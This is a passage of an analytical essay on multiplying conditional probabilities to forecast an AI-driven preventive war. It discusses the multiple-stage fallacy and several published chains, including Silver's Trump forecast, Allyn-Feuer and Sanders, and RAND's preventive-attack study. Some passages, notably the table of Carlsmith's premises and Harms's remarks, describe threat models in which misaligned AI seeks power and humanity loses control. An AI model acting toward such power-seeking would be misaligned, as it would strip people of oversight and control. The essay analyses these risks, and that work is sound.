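Other experiments concern events that can happen in several ways. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had seven branches, including a flat battery, a faulty ignition and, last, "all other problems". People estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Another group saw the diagram with three branches removed, and should have assigned the failures from those branches to "all other problems".

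Among people who were not mechanics, that category should have risen from about 8 percent to 47 percent, but it rose only to 14. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure still rose only about half as much as it should have. Splitting one branch into two also made it seem more important. A follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), attributed the underestimate mainly to people not thinking of the missing problems. For the same reason, an analyst who sees a diagram of one route to war may underestimate the probability of all the routes it omits.

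Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A more detailed description usually makes the same event seem more likely. In one of their experiments, people estimated the probability that a random death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average estimates added up to 73 percent. Naming specific alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

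Experts show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above", which got 50 percent. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69 percent, and their average for gastroenteritis was 16 percent, compared with 31 percent in the first group.

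In another of their experiments, 52 physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. The outcomes could not overlap, but the average probabilities added up to 164 percent. When medical students judged only whether the patient would survive or die in hospital, the two averages added up to 99 percent. So the physicians were neglecting alternatives that the question left unspecified, rather than simply exaggerating whatever it mentioned.

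These experiments split an event into alternatives, any one of which would be enough, whereas a chain splits it into requirements that must all be met. They therefore don't show that people underestimate the product of a chain, but they do suggest that the wording of a step affects the probability people assign to it. People will probably give a higher probability to "China attacks by hacking, covert sabotage, missile strikes or some other means" than to "China attacks", though both describe the same event. However, some later experiments found that listing untypical examples made an event seem less likely.

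Redelmeier and colleagues recommend listing the alternatives at the same level of detail as the event. For the fifth step, an analyst could write down what Chinese leaders might do instead of attacking: negotiate, steal the American models, speed up their own research, or wait. If the analyst's estimate then falls sharply, the original was probably too high.

### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

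The best evidence that multiplication helps comes from estimates of quantities. For example, one could estimate how much coffee a city drinks in a year by multiplying the population by cups per person and grams per cup. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting estimates this way improved accuracy on nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on six others. In new experiments with ten problems, 280 people and 1,078 estimates, splitting again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

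The probability of an AI-driven preventive war is uncertain and may be very small, so it resembles the problems on which splitting helped. But errors cancel less reliably when the factors are probabilities. Someone who guesses the city's population too low may guess the cups per person too high by the same factor, which cancels the error. A step with a true probability of 0.95 can be overestimated by only about 5 percent, because probabilities can't exceed 1, but it can be underestimated by much more.

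Recent tests on AI forecasters have had mixed results. Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 ways of wording a request with a plain one. They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Telling models to break the event into parts worsened the score by 0.007, and telling them to make a rough estimate from components worsened it by 0.008. Both changes were small enough to be chance. Asking for Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.03, which was too large to be chance. The models could not look anything up, so splitting a question could not lead them to new facts.

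Splitting a question worked better when it led to more research. For 500 of their questions, Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent write three to five informative subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast these, and Gemini 3 Pro then used the results to answer the main question. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4 percent of the time.

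The improvement came from better calibration, meaning that events given a 70 percent chance happened closer to 70 percent of the time. The forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. It is also unclear how much the splitting itself contributed, because the agents did extra research for the subquestions two days after the original research, and Gemini used the answers as background without multiplying them.

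*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that splits a forecast differently, starting from a base probability for the whole event and adjusting it for one factor at a time. The paper reports that, on several sets of live questions, the system was more accurate than strong AI forecasting agents that did not work this way, including some that cost much more to run. Each factor can raise or lower the estimate, so adding more factors doesn't automatically push it down. For preventive war, the equivalent would be to start from how often states have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes and adjust for the ways AI is different.

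None of these tests involved multiplying conditional probabilities for an event as rare as a great-power war, so they are only indirect evidence about a five-step chain. They do suggest that splitting a question helps most when it makes the forecaster look for evidence on each part.

It may also be hard to know in advance which parts deserve that effort. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would depend on. The researchers then generated many forecasts of each event and looked for the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. For 59 college basketball games and 15 events from Metaculus, the predictions matched the actual disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have.

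Before one basketball game, for example, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match. Missing information can't explain that failure, because the models had seen all the evidence on the games before making their predictions. Models that read one finished forecast did better but still missed many of the disagreements. In the median case, nine forecasts of a game produced 28 distinct disagreements, and five of the nine forecasts were enough to find 61 percent of them.

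An analyst who asks an AI model which step in a war chain matters most should therefore be wary of its answer. A better test is to have several people, or several runs of a model, estimate the whole chain independently, and then work out how much each step contributes to the gaps between their totals, as in the comparison of the sceptic and the worried analyst.

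## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and assumed a 50 percent chance at each, as Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reported. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 percent, which Silver rounded up. Trump won the nomination the following year, and the forecast became the standard example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

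Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, accuses people who estimate this way of three mistakes:

- They don't condition fully on the earlier stages. Even someone who knows the rule will tend to update too little, because imagining that a surprising thing has happened changes people's minds less than seeing it happen.
- They ignore other ways to reach the outcome, so some of the stages they list aren't needed.
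- They are reluctant to give any stage a probability near one, so the total shrinks as the list gets longer.

Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a small answer will be tempted to list more stages.

### What went wrong in Silver's forecast

Silver's stages were an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's estimate of 50 percent for each of the last two implied a 25 percent chance of passing both, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent.

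A candidate who had survived four stages was stronger than the one Silver had pictured in August. Whatever carried Trump through the early stages would probably help him in the later ones too, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been well above 50 percent. The nomination rules had also begun to help him by January, according to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*.

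The markets' 74 percent is not quite a fair test of Silver's 25 percent, because traders knew how easily Trump had passed the first four stages, not just that he had passed them. In August, Silver would have had to average over cases where Trump passed narrowly and cases where he passed easily. Even so, 25 percent looks much too low.

It is harder to say whether the 2 percent was wrong. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's argument, accepts that a low estimate may have been reasonable in advance. Silver could have kept the total of 1.6 percent and matched the markets by giving the first four stages about 38 percent each and the last two a combined 74 percent. In a post-mortem excerpted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low but 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate. He would have needed to give each of the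 six stages 68 to 73 percent, if all were equal, to reach 10 to 15 percent.

Silver had already moved away from his own chain of probabilities by then. In early January 2016 he put Trump's chances at 12 or 13 percent, according to Morris (2016). With four stages left, the 50 percent rule would have given about 6 percent.

Yudkowsky didn't think that ignoring other routes mattered much in this case. But Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to survive the endgame as Silver described it. Without that stage, the product doubles to 3.1 percent.

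The markets' 74 percent also illustrates the reluctance to use high numbers. Yudkowsky splits it into roughly 90 percent for winning enough delegates and 80 percent for then winning at the convention. A forecaster proposing those two numbers without market prices to support them would have sounded overconfident.

### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had conditioned each probability on the earlier steps and had explained this in a footnote. For example, he thought simulating his brain was fairly unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had got as far as trying would probably have very cheap computers.

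Kaufman had also considered other routes, and put the chance of physically reviving a frozen body, rather than scanning its brain, below 0.1 percent. He wanted cryonics to work and was not looking for a low probability. Before building the model, he had decided how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He conceded that it is very hard to reason as though several surprising things had already happened. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gave an example. If organisations kept people safely frozen until revival became conceivable, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that someone had developed revival technology. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to think of such explanations and adjust dozens of numbers for each.

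Kaufman still defends the method. Companies routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the completion rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But companies can measure those rates from thousands of customers, and no one has observed a government deciding whether to attack a rival's AGI project. Better support comes from a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters broke questions into stages "all the time". Those questions were about world events, although most had deadlines of months rather than decades.

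Some commenters objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. The chain rule is valid for any number of steps, so a critic has to show that a particular probability is wrong or that the author has left out a route to the outcome.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe in six steps, accepts that such estimates raise questions about the fallacy. But he argues that refusing to break a claim into parts can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. The marble experiments described earlier support his argument, because people overestimated the chance that every draw would be red. Anyone who rejects multiplication still has to estimate the probability of the whole event, and a direct guess can also be wrong.

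Besides identifying three mistakes, Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. His two examples, one of them disputed, are too few to show that the method usually fails, but they do show how a forecaster who understands probability can misuse the method.

### The same mistake in reverse

An analyst can also make an event look too likely by listing many alternative routes to it and giving each too high a probability. Suppose there are ten mutually exclusive routes to a war, each with a true probability of 0.5 percent, for a total of 5 percent. An analyst who gives each route 3 percent, because 0.5 percent sounds absurdly precise, gets a total of 30 percent.

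This mistake is easy to miss because few people write out the sum. They are more likely to say that a war is probable because it could start in many ways. The physicians whose probabilities for four exclusive outcomes added up to 164 percent made a similar error.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, shows how a chain can have the same effect. To survive the next hundred years with superintelligence, humanity has to survive each year. A forecaster who knows nothing about the year 2093 might consider 99 percent a cautious estimate of the chance of surviving it. Using that estimate for all hundred years gives a 37 percent chance of survival and a 63 percent chance of extinction. The forecaster has again avoided a probability closer to one, but this time doing so raises the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

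Any estimate can therefore come out low or high depending on which side the author describes in detail. In a reply to Kaufman, Yudkowsky said he could make cryonics sound almost certain to succeed by lumping the possible failures into one or two categories and listing the possible successes separately.

### Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is the best-known chained estimate of an AI catastrophe. It concerns AI systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend and seek power over people as a result. The report calls such systems misaligned. Carlsmith's numbers for events by 2070 were:

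| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control | 40% |
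| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. Within the six premises, faster AI progress alone could not explain the increase, because raising the first premise's probability to 100 percent gives only 7.9 percent. He must also have raised at least one other probability or given some weight to routes outside the chain.

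Carlsmith had considered those routes. People might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally release misaligned systems that nobody found attractive to use. He doubted that such cases made up more than about half of the risk. But even within that limit, the total could be about twice the product, or about 10 percent instead of 5.

Carlsmith also tried to guard against the effects of the argument's length and wording. An appendix restates the argument with fewer premises, both as a list of things that would lead to catastrophe and as a list of things that would prevent it. If an author gets very different totals from the different versions, at least some of the numbers are wrong. He acknowledged that rewording the premises does not account for catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false.

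He was uncertain about the 5 percent estimate and gave a range from 0.1 to 40 percent. He expected people who rejected his total to disagree mainly with his numbers for particular premises, rather than with the practice of assigning them. A chain of premises is useful for locating disagreements of that kind, but critics who doubt that anyone can condition on six premises have little to say about any single number.

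### A 0.4 percent estimate for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used a much longer chain of conditional probabilities. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than people cost, and they set the limit at $25 an hour. This is much more demanding than the definition of AGI used here, which covers only cognitive tasks.

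| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| People invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
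| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

In the paper's section "Is our framework a trick?", Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Silver's forecast as a warning. They deny ignoring other routes or using unconditional probabilities. For instance, they expect far more chip factories and a higher risk of war in a world on its way to transformative AGI than they would otherwise. They offer their 41 percent estimate for 2100 as evidence that their method can produce high numbers.

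The method can produce a high estimate for 2100, but only because the individual probabilities for that year are high. This does not show whether the probabilities for 2043 are properly conditioned on the earlier steps having happened. The paper suggests that readers who think some steps are almost certain to happen together should keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100 percent. If the five technical steps all depended on the same fast progress, this would leave 16 percent for running costs and about 38 percent for the other five steps combined. The product would be 6 percent, 15 times the published figure.

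Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not discuss Yudkowsky's third charge, the reluctance to use probabilities near one. One of their forecasting principles is to avoid extreme confidence unless there are good arguments for it, and they find it hard to be more than 80 percent confident that war won't interfere or more than 90 percent confident that pandemics won't. Applying that principle to each of ten steps made them 99.6 percent confident that transformative AGI would not arrive by 2043.

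#### The step for war

The war step is closest to preventive war. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 40 percent chance that a severe war breaks out by 2042 if the world is on course for transformative AGI, and a 75 percent chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, so the chance of derailment by war is 30 percent. They imagine Russian or Chinese leaders watching an American company approach AGI, with little time to react, and mention nuclear, conventional, cyber and economic attacks.

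Most of the 40 percent comes from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could happen for reasons unrelated to AGI, so the figure is not an estimate of preventive war. Before considering AGI, the two forecasters lean towards about a 30 percent chance of an attack on Taiwan and a 10 percent chance of a global war. The chance of at least one is between 30 and 40 percent, depending on how much the two overlap. They write that progress towards AGI raises their estimate "substantially", but their final figure of 40 percent allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points.

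The order of the steps is also a problem. The war step comes after the step for massive growth in chip production, but war causes delay mainly by stopping chip production. If the world has already built the factories, no war can have stopped it from building them. According to a footnote, it might make more sense to estimate chip production on the assumption that nothing has derailed progress, but the footnote doesn't give a figure for the difference. The difference would be small here, since raising the war step from 70 to 95 percent only raises the total from 0.40 to 0.54 percent.

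#### The estimate at the end of 2026

Some of the forecast's probabilities already look too low, though nobody can score it until 2043. The paper cites walking robots, self-driving cars, radiology and a failed simulation of a worm's nervous system as evidence that the algorithms still had far to go. Since then, AI agents have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and some leading researchers expect AGI within three years.

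Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also doubted that AI would rapidly speed up its own development. They cited steam engines, which helped people mine coal for more steam engines without causing a sudden jump in growth. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly through help from AI, is evidence against their view of software. It is much weaker evidence about robots or chip factories, which take years to build.

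The 16 percent for running costs is based on comparing computers with the human brain. Tom Davidson's related 2023 forecast also started from the brain's computing power and gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* comments that even 2043 now feels rather late. That is one blogger's impression, but it suggests that forecasts based on the brain have predicted AGI too late.

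Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that an analyst today gave 95 percent to each of the two software steps and 90 percent to running costs. With the other seven numbers unchanged, the total would rise from 0.4 to about 8.5 percent. Dropping the step about robots, which AGI in the cognitive sense does not need, would raise it to 14 percent.

The paper also says that readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce the chances of derailment, because a war or pandemic would have less time to intervene. Halving each of those chances brings the total to about 24 percent. News about software should therefore also change the analyst's estimates of derailment by war or pandemic, which is easy to forget when the ten probabilities are listed separately.

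### Why "I conditioned" is not enough

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog recently used a chain to dispute *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The blogger lists five ways that humanity might escape, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed:

| Way to escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
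|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| An alarming near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |
| All five fail | | 2.6% |

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and argued that the estimate avoided it because each number was explicitly conditional. Harms replied that calling the numbers conditional does not make them so. Bentham's Bulldog had also defended the result by taking "the outside view on each step", meaning a general judgement that each step is uncertain. Harms objected that a forecaster can't rely on general judgements while imagining a specific world in which several surprising things have already gone wrong.

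The two 70 percent figures illustrate the difficulty. If ordinary training fails to make superintelligent AI safe, that is evidence that alignment is hard, so better methods are also less likely to work. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and ordinary training and better methods each work 95 percent of the time if alignment is easy and 45 percent if it is hard. Each then has a 70 percent chance of working overall. But once ordinary training has failed, the chance that alignment is hard rises to about 92 percent, and the chance that better methods work falls to 49 percent. The blogger's total would then rise from 2.6 to 4.4 percent.

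This doesn't prove that Bentham's Bulldog made a mistake. Perhaps the blogger would have given better methods a 90 percent chance if nothing had gone wrong, and had already lowered it to 70. Readers can't tell, because the review gives only one number for each step. If it also gave the unconditional probability, they could see how much the blogger had updated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list which of their numbers would be higher or lower without the earlier steps, but not by how much.

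Harms adds that the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. One powerful AI might seize control even if most were safe, or people might gradually lose their influence as they competed with AI. He also mentions deliberate misuse, but Bentham's Bulldog had estimated that separately, at about 8 percent. Leaving a route out of the chain doesn't understate the total risk if the author adds it afterwards.

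Harms is not neutral, since he is Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, which has campaigned for a halt to frontier AI. He still agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes good. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people also make the opposite mistake, by failing to multiply the probabilities of the many claims an argument depends on.

### The charges against the preventive-war chain

Failing to condition each step on the earlier ones is the most serious danger for the five-step chain. In the example with fast and slow AI progress, this error made the total less than a quarter of what it should have been. If an analyst thinks today's Chinese leaders are nearly as likely to attack as leaders who had lived through the first four steps would be, the analyst probably hasn't fully conditioned on those steps.

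Writing a short history of how the first four steps came true may help before estimating the fifth. The history might include a sudden American breakthrough, a failed attempt to steal the model and a warning from Chinese military planners that their options would soon expire. It should also include reasons to expect restraint. For example, if the United States kept racing openly, it may have had good reason to think China wouldn't attack.

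The charge of ignoring other routes also applies, even to wars that match the end event exactly. The earlier wording of the first step requires most members of a panel of researchers to judge that AGI is within two years. Chinese leaders could reach that conclusion and attack while the panel was still divided. The war would happen without the first step, just as Trump won without a convention fight. The fourth step also requires an option that delays American AI by six months, but China might attack for a delay of a few weeks if it only wanted to force negotiations.

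A vague step such as "AGI comes near" covers almost every preventive war over AI, but nobody can check whether it has happened. Making the step precise enough to check easily excludes some of the wars that the chain is supposed to count, so the analyst has to add those back. If the estimate is also meant to cover wars that the United States or Russia might start, the analyst has to add those too.

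Reluctance to assign probabilities near 100 percent matters less. It could affect the first two steps, since AGI may already count as near and every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. An analyst who gave these steps 75 and 60 percent when the right numbers were 97 and 95 would cut the total roughly in half. But the chain is short, and an analyst who avoids extreme probabilities would probably also overestimate the low probability that leaders choose open strikes, which could more than offset the error.

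### A short test for any published chain

A reader can check a chain without being an expert on its subject:

1. Imagine that the news has just reported every step except the last. Would you bet on the last step at the published odds?
2. Look for the author's unconditional probability for each step. If it equals the conditional one throughout, ask why the earlier steps make no difference.
3. Try to describe a case in which the end event happens although one of the steps is false. If this is easy, the product leaves out part of the risk.
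4. Merge the steps into two or three and estimate again. The total should stay about the same.
5. Estimate the chance that the event does not happen, listing the ways it could be avoided in as much detail as the original steps. The two answers should add up to 100 percent.

Delaney's chain for MAIM does well on the fourth check because it has only three premises, but it has more trouble with the first. Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down after Chinese attacks have delayed its AI by at least six months. A reader who pictures corrupted training runs and repeated power failures might agree, but one who pictures dead researchers or a missile strike on Virginia might expect the American public to demand retaliation. The premise covers all of these attacks, so the reader has to decide how likely each one is before accepting the 60 percent.

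A reader can learn from a failed check that an estimate needs revising, and sometimes whether it is too high or too low, but not by how much. Silver's own correction raised his estimate of Trump's chances only from 2 percent to 10 or 15 percent.

Readers can also check the estimate later if the author has published the individual steps. Suppose most of the panel announces in 2028 that AGI is within two years. Readers can then multiply the remaining probabilities and compare the result with their own estimate of the risk of war at that point, as Yudkowsky did with Trump's last two stages. If their estimate is three times as high, the author probably underestimated how much the first step would raise the probabilities of the others.

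## Adding other routes and checking the total

The five-step chain covers only one route to war, in which a lagging China attacks a leading United States. An AI-driven preventive war could also start in other ways, so if the chain's numbers are right, their product is a lower bound on the total probability. If the numbers are too high, the product could exceed the true total. To estimate the total, an analyst has to estimate the other routes, combine them with this one, and compare the result with estimates that don't depend on the chain.

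### Attacks by the leading state

A state that already has AGI may attack to stop others from getting it. If the United States had AGI and China were a year behind, American leaders might strike Chinese data centres before China caught up. In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared this risk with the risk of an attack by the lagging state. They developed a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war, applied it to AGI, and analysed three scenarios. They concluded that such a war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

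Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four main variables. In plainer words, they are:

- what kind of shift in power leaders expect
- how well the different preventive strategies would work
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including excessive demands the rival might make once it is stronger

The first three correspond roughly to the third, fourth and fifth steps of the chain. The last has no step of its own and fits best in the fifth, since leaders who already expect a fight or an ultimatum lose less by attacking now. According to the study, the odds of an attack are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

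Leaders at the fifth step already hold most of those beliefs, because the third step requires them. The study's low probability is for war overall, so it can be used to check the chain's total but not as the probability for the fifth step. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less reassuring about leaders who have reached that point. It notes that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and argues that a state might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

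The wording of the finding about monopolies also changed. The first version compares the chances of preventive *war*, while the later one, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive *attacks*. An American cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory would fit the second wording but probably not the first, so an analyst estimating the chance of war still has to ask how often such attacks escalate.

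A government that already has AGI might be readier to attack than one that lags behind, because it knows what AGI can do while the lagging government has to guess. It might also use its AI to plan the attack or defend against retaliation. Past strikes on nuclear programmes support this, since the attackers outside full-scale wars were all stronger states that had nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly did.

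But China has nuclear weapons, and in the closest precedent, the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, although it had a nuclear monopoly until 1949. The Truman administration studied preventive war early in the Cold War and rejected it, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). A leading state can also try to stay ahead by restricting chip exports or speeding up its own research.

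A preventive attack by the United States on China needs its own chain, in which the United States reaches AGI, sees China close behind, regards the loss of its monopoly as dangerous, has a workable military option and chooses force. The analyst can't copy numbers from the chain for a Chinese attack, because the targets, defences and leaders are different.

### Third states and repeated crises

Russia, the most obvious third state, might attack the United States, China or both, or accidentally start a war between them. The National Academies recall that people in the 1960s worried that another nuclear-armed state might provoke a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Something similar could happen if Russian saboteurs hit American data centres and Washington blamed Beijing.

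The same two states might also go through several crises, but a single chain describes only one. If each crisis had an independent 2 percent chance of leading to war, five crises would bring the risk to 9.6 percent (1 − 0.98⁵).

Real crises would not be independent, because the same leaders might handle all of them. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the leaders are cautious, with a 0.5 percent risk of war in each crisis, and a 20 percent chance that they are reckless, with an 8 percent risk. The risk in the first crisis is still 2 percent, but the risk over five crises is 8.8 percent instead of the 9.6 percent for independent crises. Each crisis that ends peacefully is some evidence that the leaders are cautious. After five peaceful crises, the risk in the sixth is about 1.6 percent.

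### Combining the routes

To combine routes, the analyst first widens the end event to cover them all, for example "before 1 January 2036, one state attacks another mainly to stop or delay its AI development, and at least 1,000 people die in the fighting within a year." Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of such a war is 4 percent through an American attack to preserve a monopoly, 3 percent through a Chinese attack to prevent one, and 1 percent through a Russian attack. The order of the first two figures follows Burdette and Demelash's ranking.

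If the routes are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add up to 8 percent. The analyst can make them mutually exclusive by counting only the first war, but each probability must then be the chance that the first war happens by that route.

If the routes are independent, more than one of them could happen, and adding would count those cases twice. For two routes with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance of at least one is:

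P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to war is 1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 7.8 percent. Adding their probabilities gives 8 percent, which is nearly the same because each probability is small. With probabilities of 40, 30 and 10 percent, the sum would be 80 percent, but the correct answer would be about 62 percent.

Shared causes also make little difference to the total if each route's own probability is right. Suppose the risk exists only if AI progress is fast, which has a 30 percent chance. In that case, the three routes have probabilities of 13.3, 10 and 3.3 percent, and the chance of at least one is 24.6 percent. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 7.4 percent overall. By contrast, ignoring the shared cause when multiplying the five steps made the answer too low by a factor of 4.6.

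Shared causes still matter because an error in estimating one affects every route that depends on it. If the chance of fast progress is really 60 percent, all three routes are twice as likely as the analyst thought, and the total rises to 14.8 percent. The analyst therefore can't count on an overestimate of one route to cancel an underestimate of another. Adding many routes with slightly inflated probabilities can also make the total too high, which is the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

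### Forecasts and historical rates of war

The probability of a preventive war over AI between the United States and China can't exceed the probability of a war between them from any cause, provided that both figures cover the same actors and dates and define war the same way. In the illustration, these two countries account for 7 of the 8 percentage points, so 7 percent is the figure to compare with the probability of war from any cause.

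Forecasts of great-power war in general could also serve as a check. In 80,000 Hours' *Great power war*, Stephen Clare puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three. Clare notes that there have been about two great-power wars per century over the past 500 years, a rate of about 2 percent a year.

The table compares these figures with the two US–China forecasts mentioned earlier. The last column converts each one to the nine years from 2027 to 2035, assuming the risk is the same every year.

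| Source | What it covers | Original figure | 2027–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths | 49% before 2050 | 23% |
| Forum commenter | Serious US–China war | 10–20% by 2050 | 4–8% |
| Clare | Any great-power war | About 33% before 2050 | 15% |
| Historical rate | Any great-power war | 2% a year | 17% |

The 7 percent estimate is well below the Metaculus figure, but this is a weak check because the Metaculus question sets such a low threshold for deaths. The estimate looks high compared with the commenter's 4 to 8 percent, because it would leave little or no probability for a war over Taiwan, which many people consider the most likely cause of a war between the two countries.

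The converted figures are not strict upper limits, because the risk may vary from year to year. If AGI is close around 2030, the years just before and after may be the most dangerous. The unconverted forecasts are safer upper limits, since any war before 2036 is also a war before 2050, but they are too high to rule out much.

AI could raise the risk above the historical rate, since none of those wars happened while one side was close to AGI. But the rate may have fallen since 1945, for instance because nuclear weapons have made great-power war so destructive. At 2 percent a year, there would be only about a 20 percent chance of going 80 years without such a war. Clare thinks this is some evidence of a lower risk, but not enough to be confident.

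Suppose that, before considering the long peace, an analyst thinks the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.5 percent. Eighty years without war have a probability of about 20 percent at the higher rate and 67 percent at the lower one, so the chance that the higher rate is correct falls from 50 to 23 percent. The risk over the next nine years is then about 7 percent, instead of the 17 percent implied by the higher rate alone. Because this figure covers every pair of great powers, an estimate of 7 percent for a single cause of war between one pair looks very high, unless AI has greatly changed the risk.

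### Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

People have used similar chains of probabilities for longer to estimate the risk of nuclear war, so those estimates offer a test of the method. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, published one in March 2008, and his *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) explains it for students. To keep the analysis manageable, his estimate covers only wars that start with a crisis over Cuba.

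| Step | Probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a major Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three such events from 1960 to 2010 |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did, in 1962 |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Views of people involved in the 1962 crisis |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgement |
| Product | 0.02–0.5% a year | |

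Hellman had only a little historical data for the first two steps. His estimate for the first step uses three events in 50 years, which are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 18 percent a year. The second step depends on a single crisis.

The third step required more judgement. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 percent. Hellman gave Bundy's view little weight because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. They also paid little attention to the possibility that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons, and the troops did have them. This is a good reason to discount Bundy's estimate, but using 1 percent as the low end of the third step would cut the low end of the product by a factor of ten, to 0.002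 percent a year.

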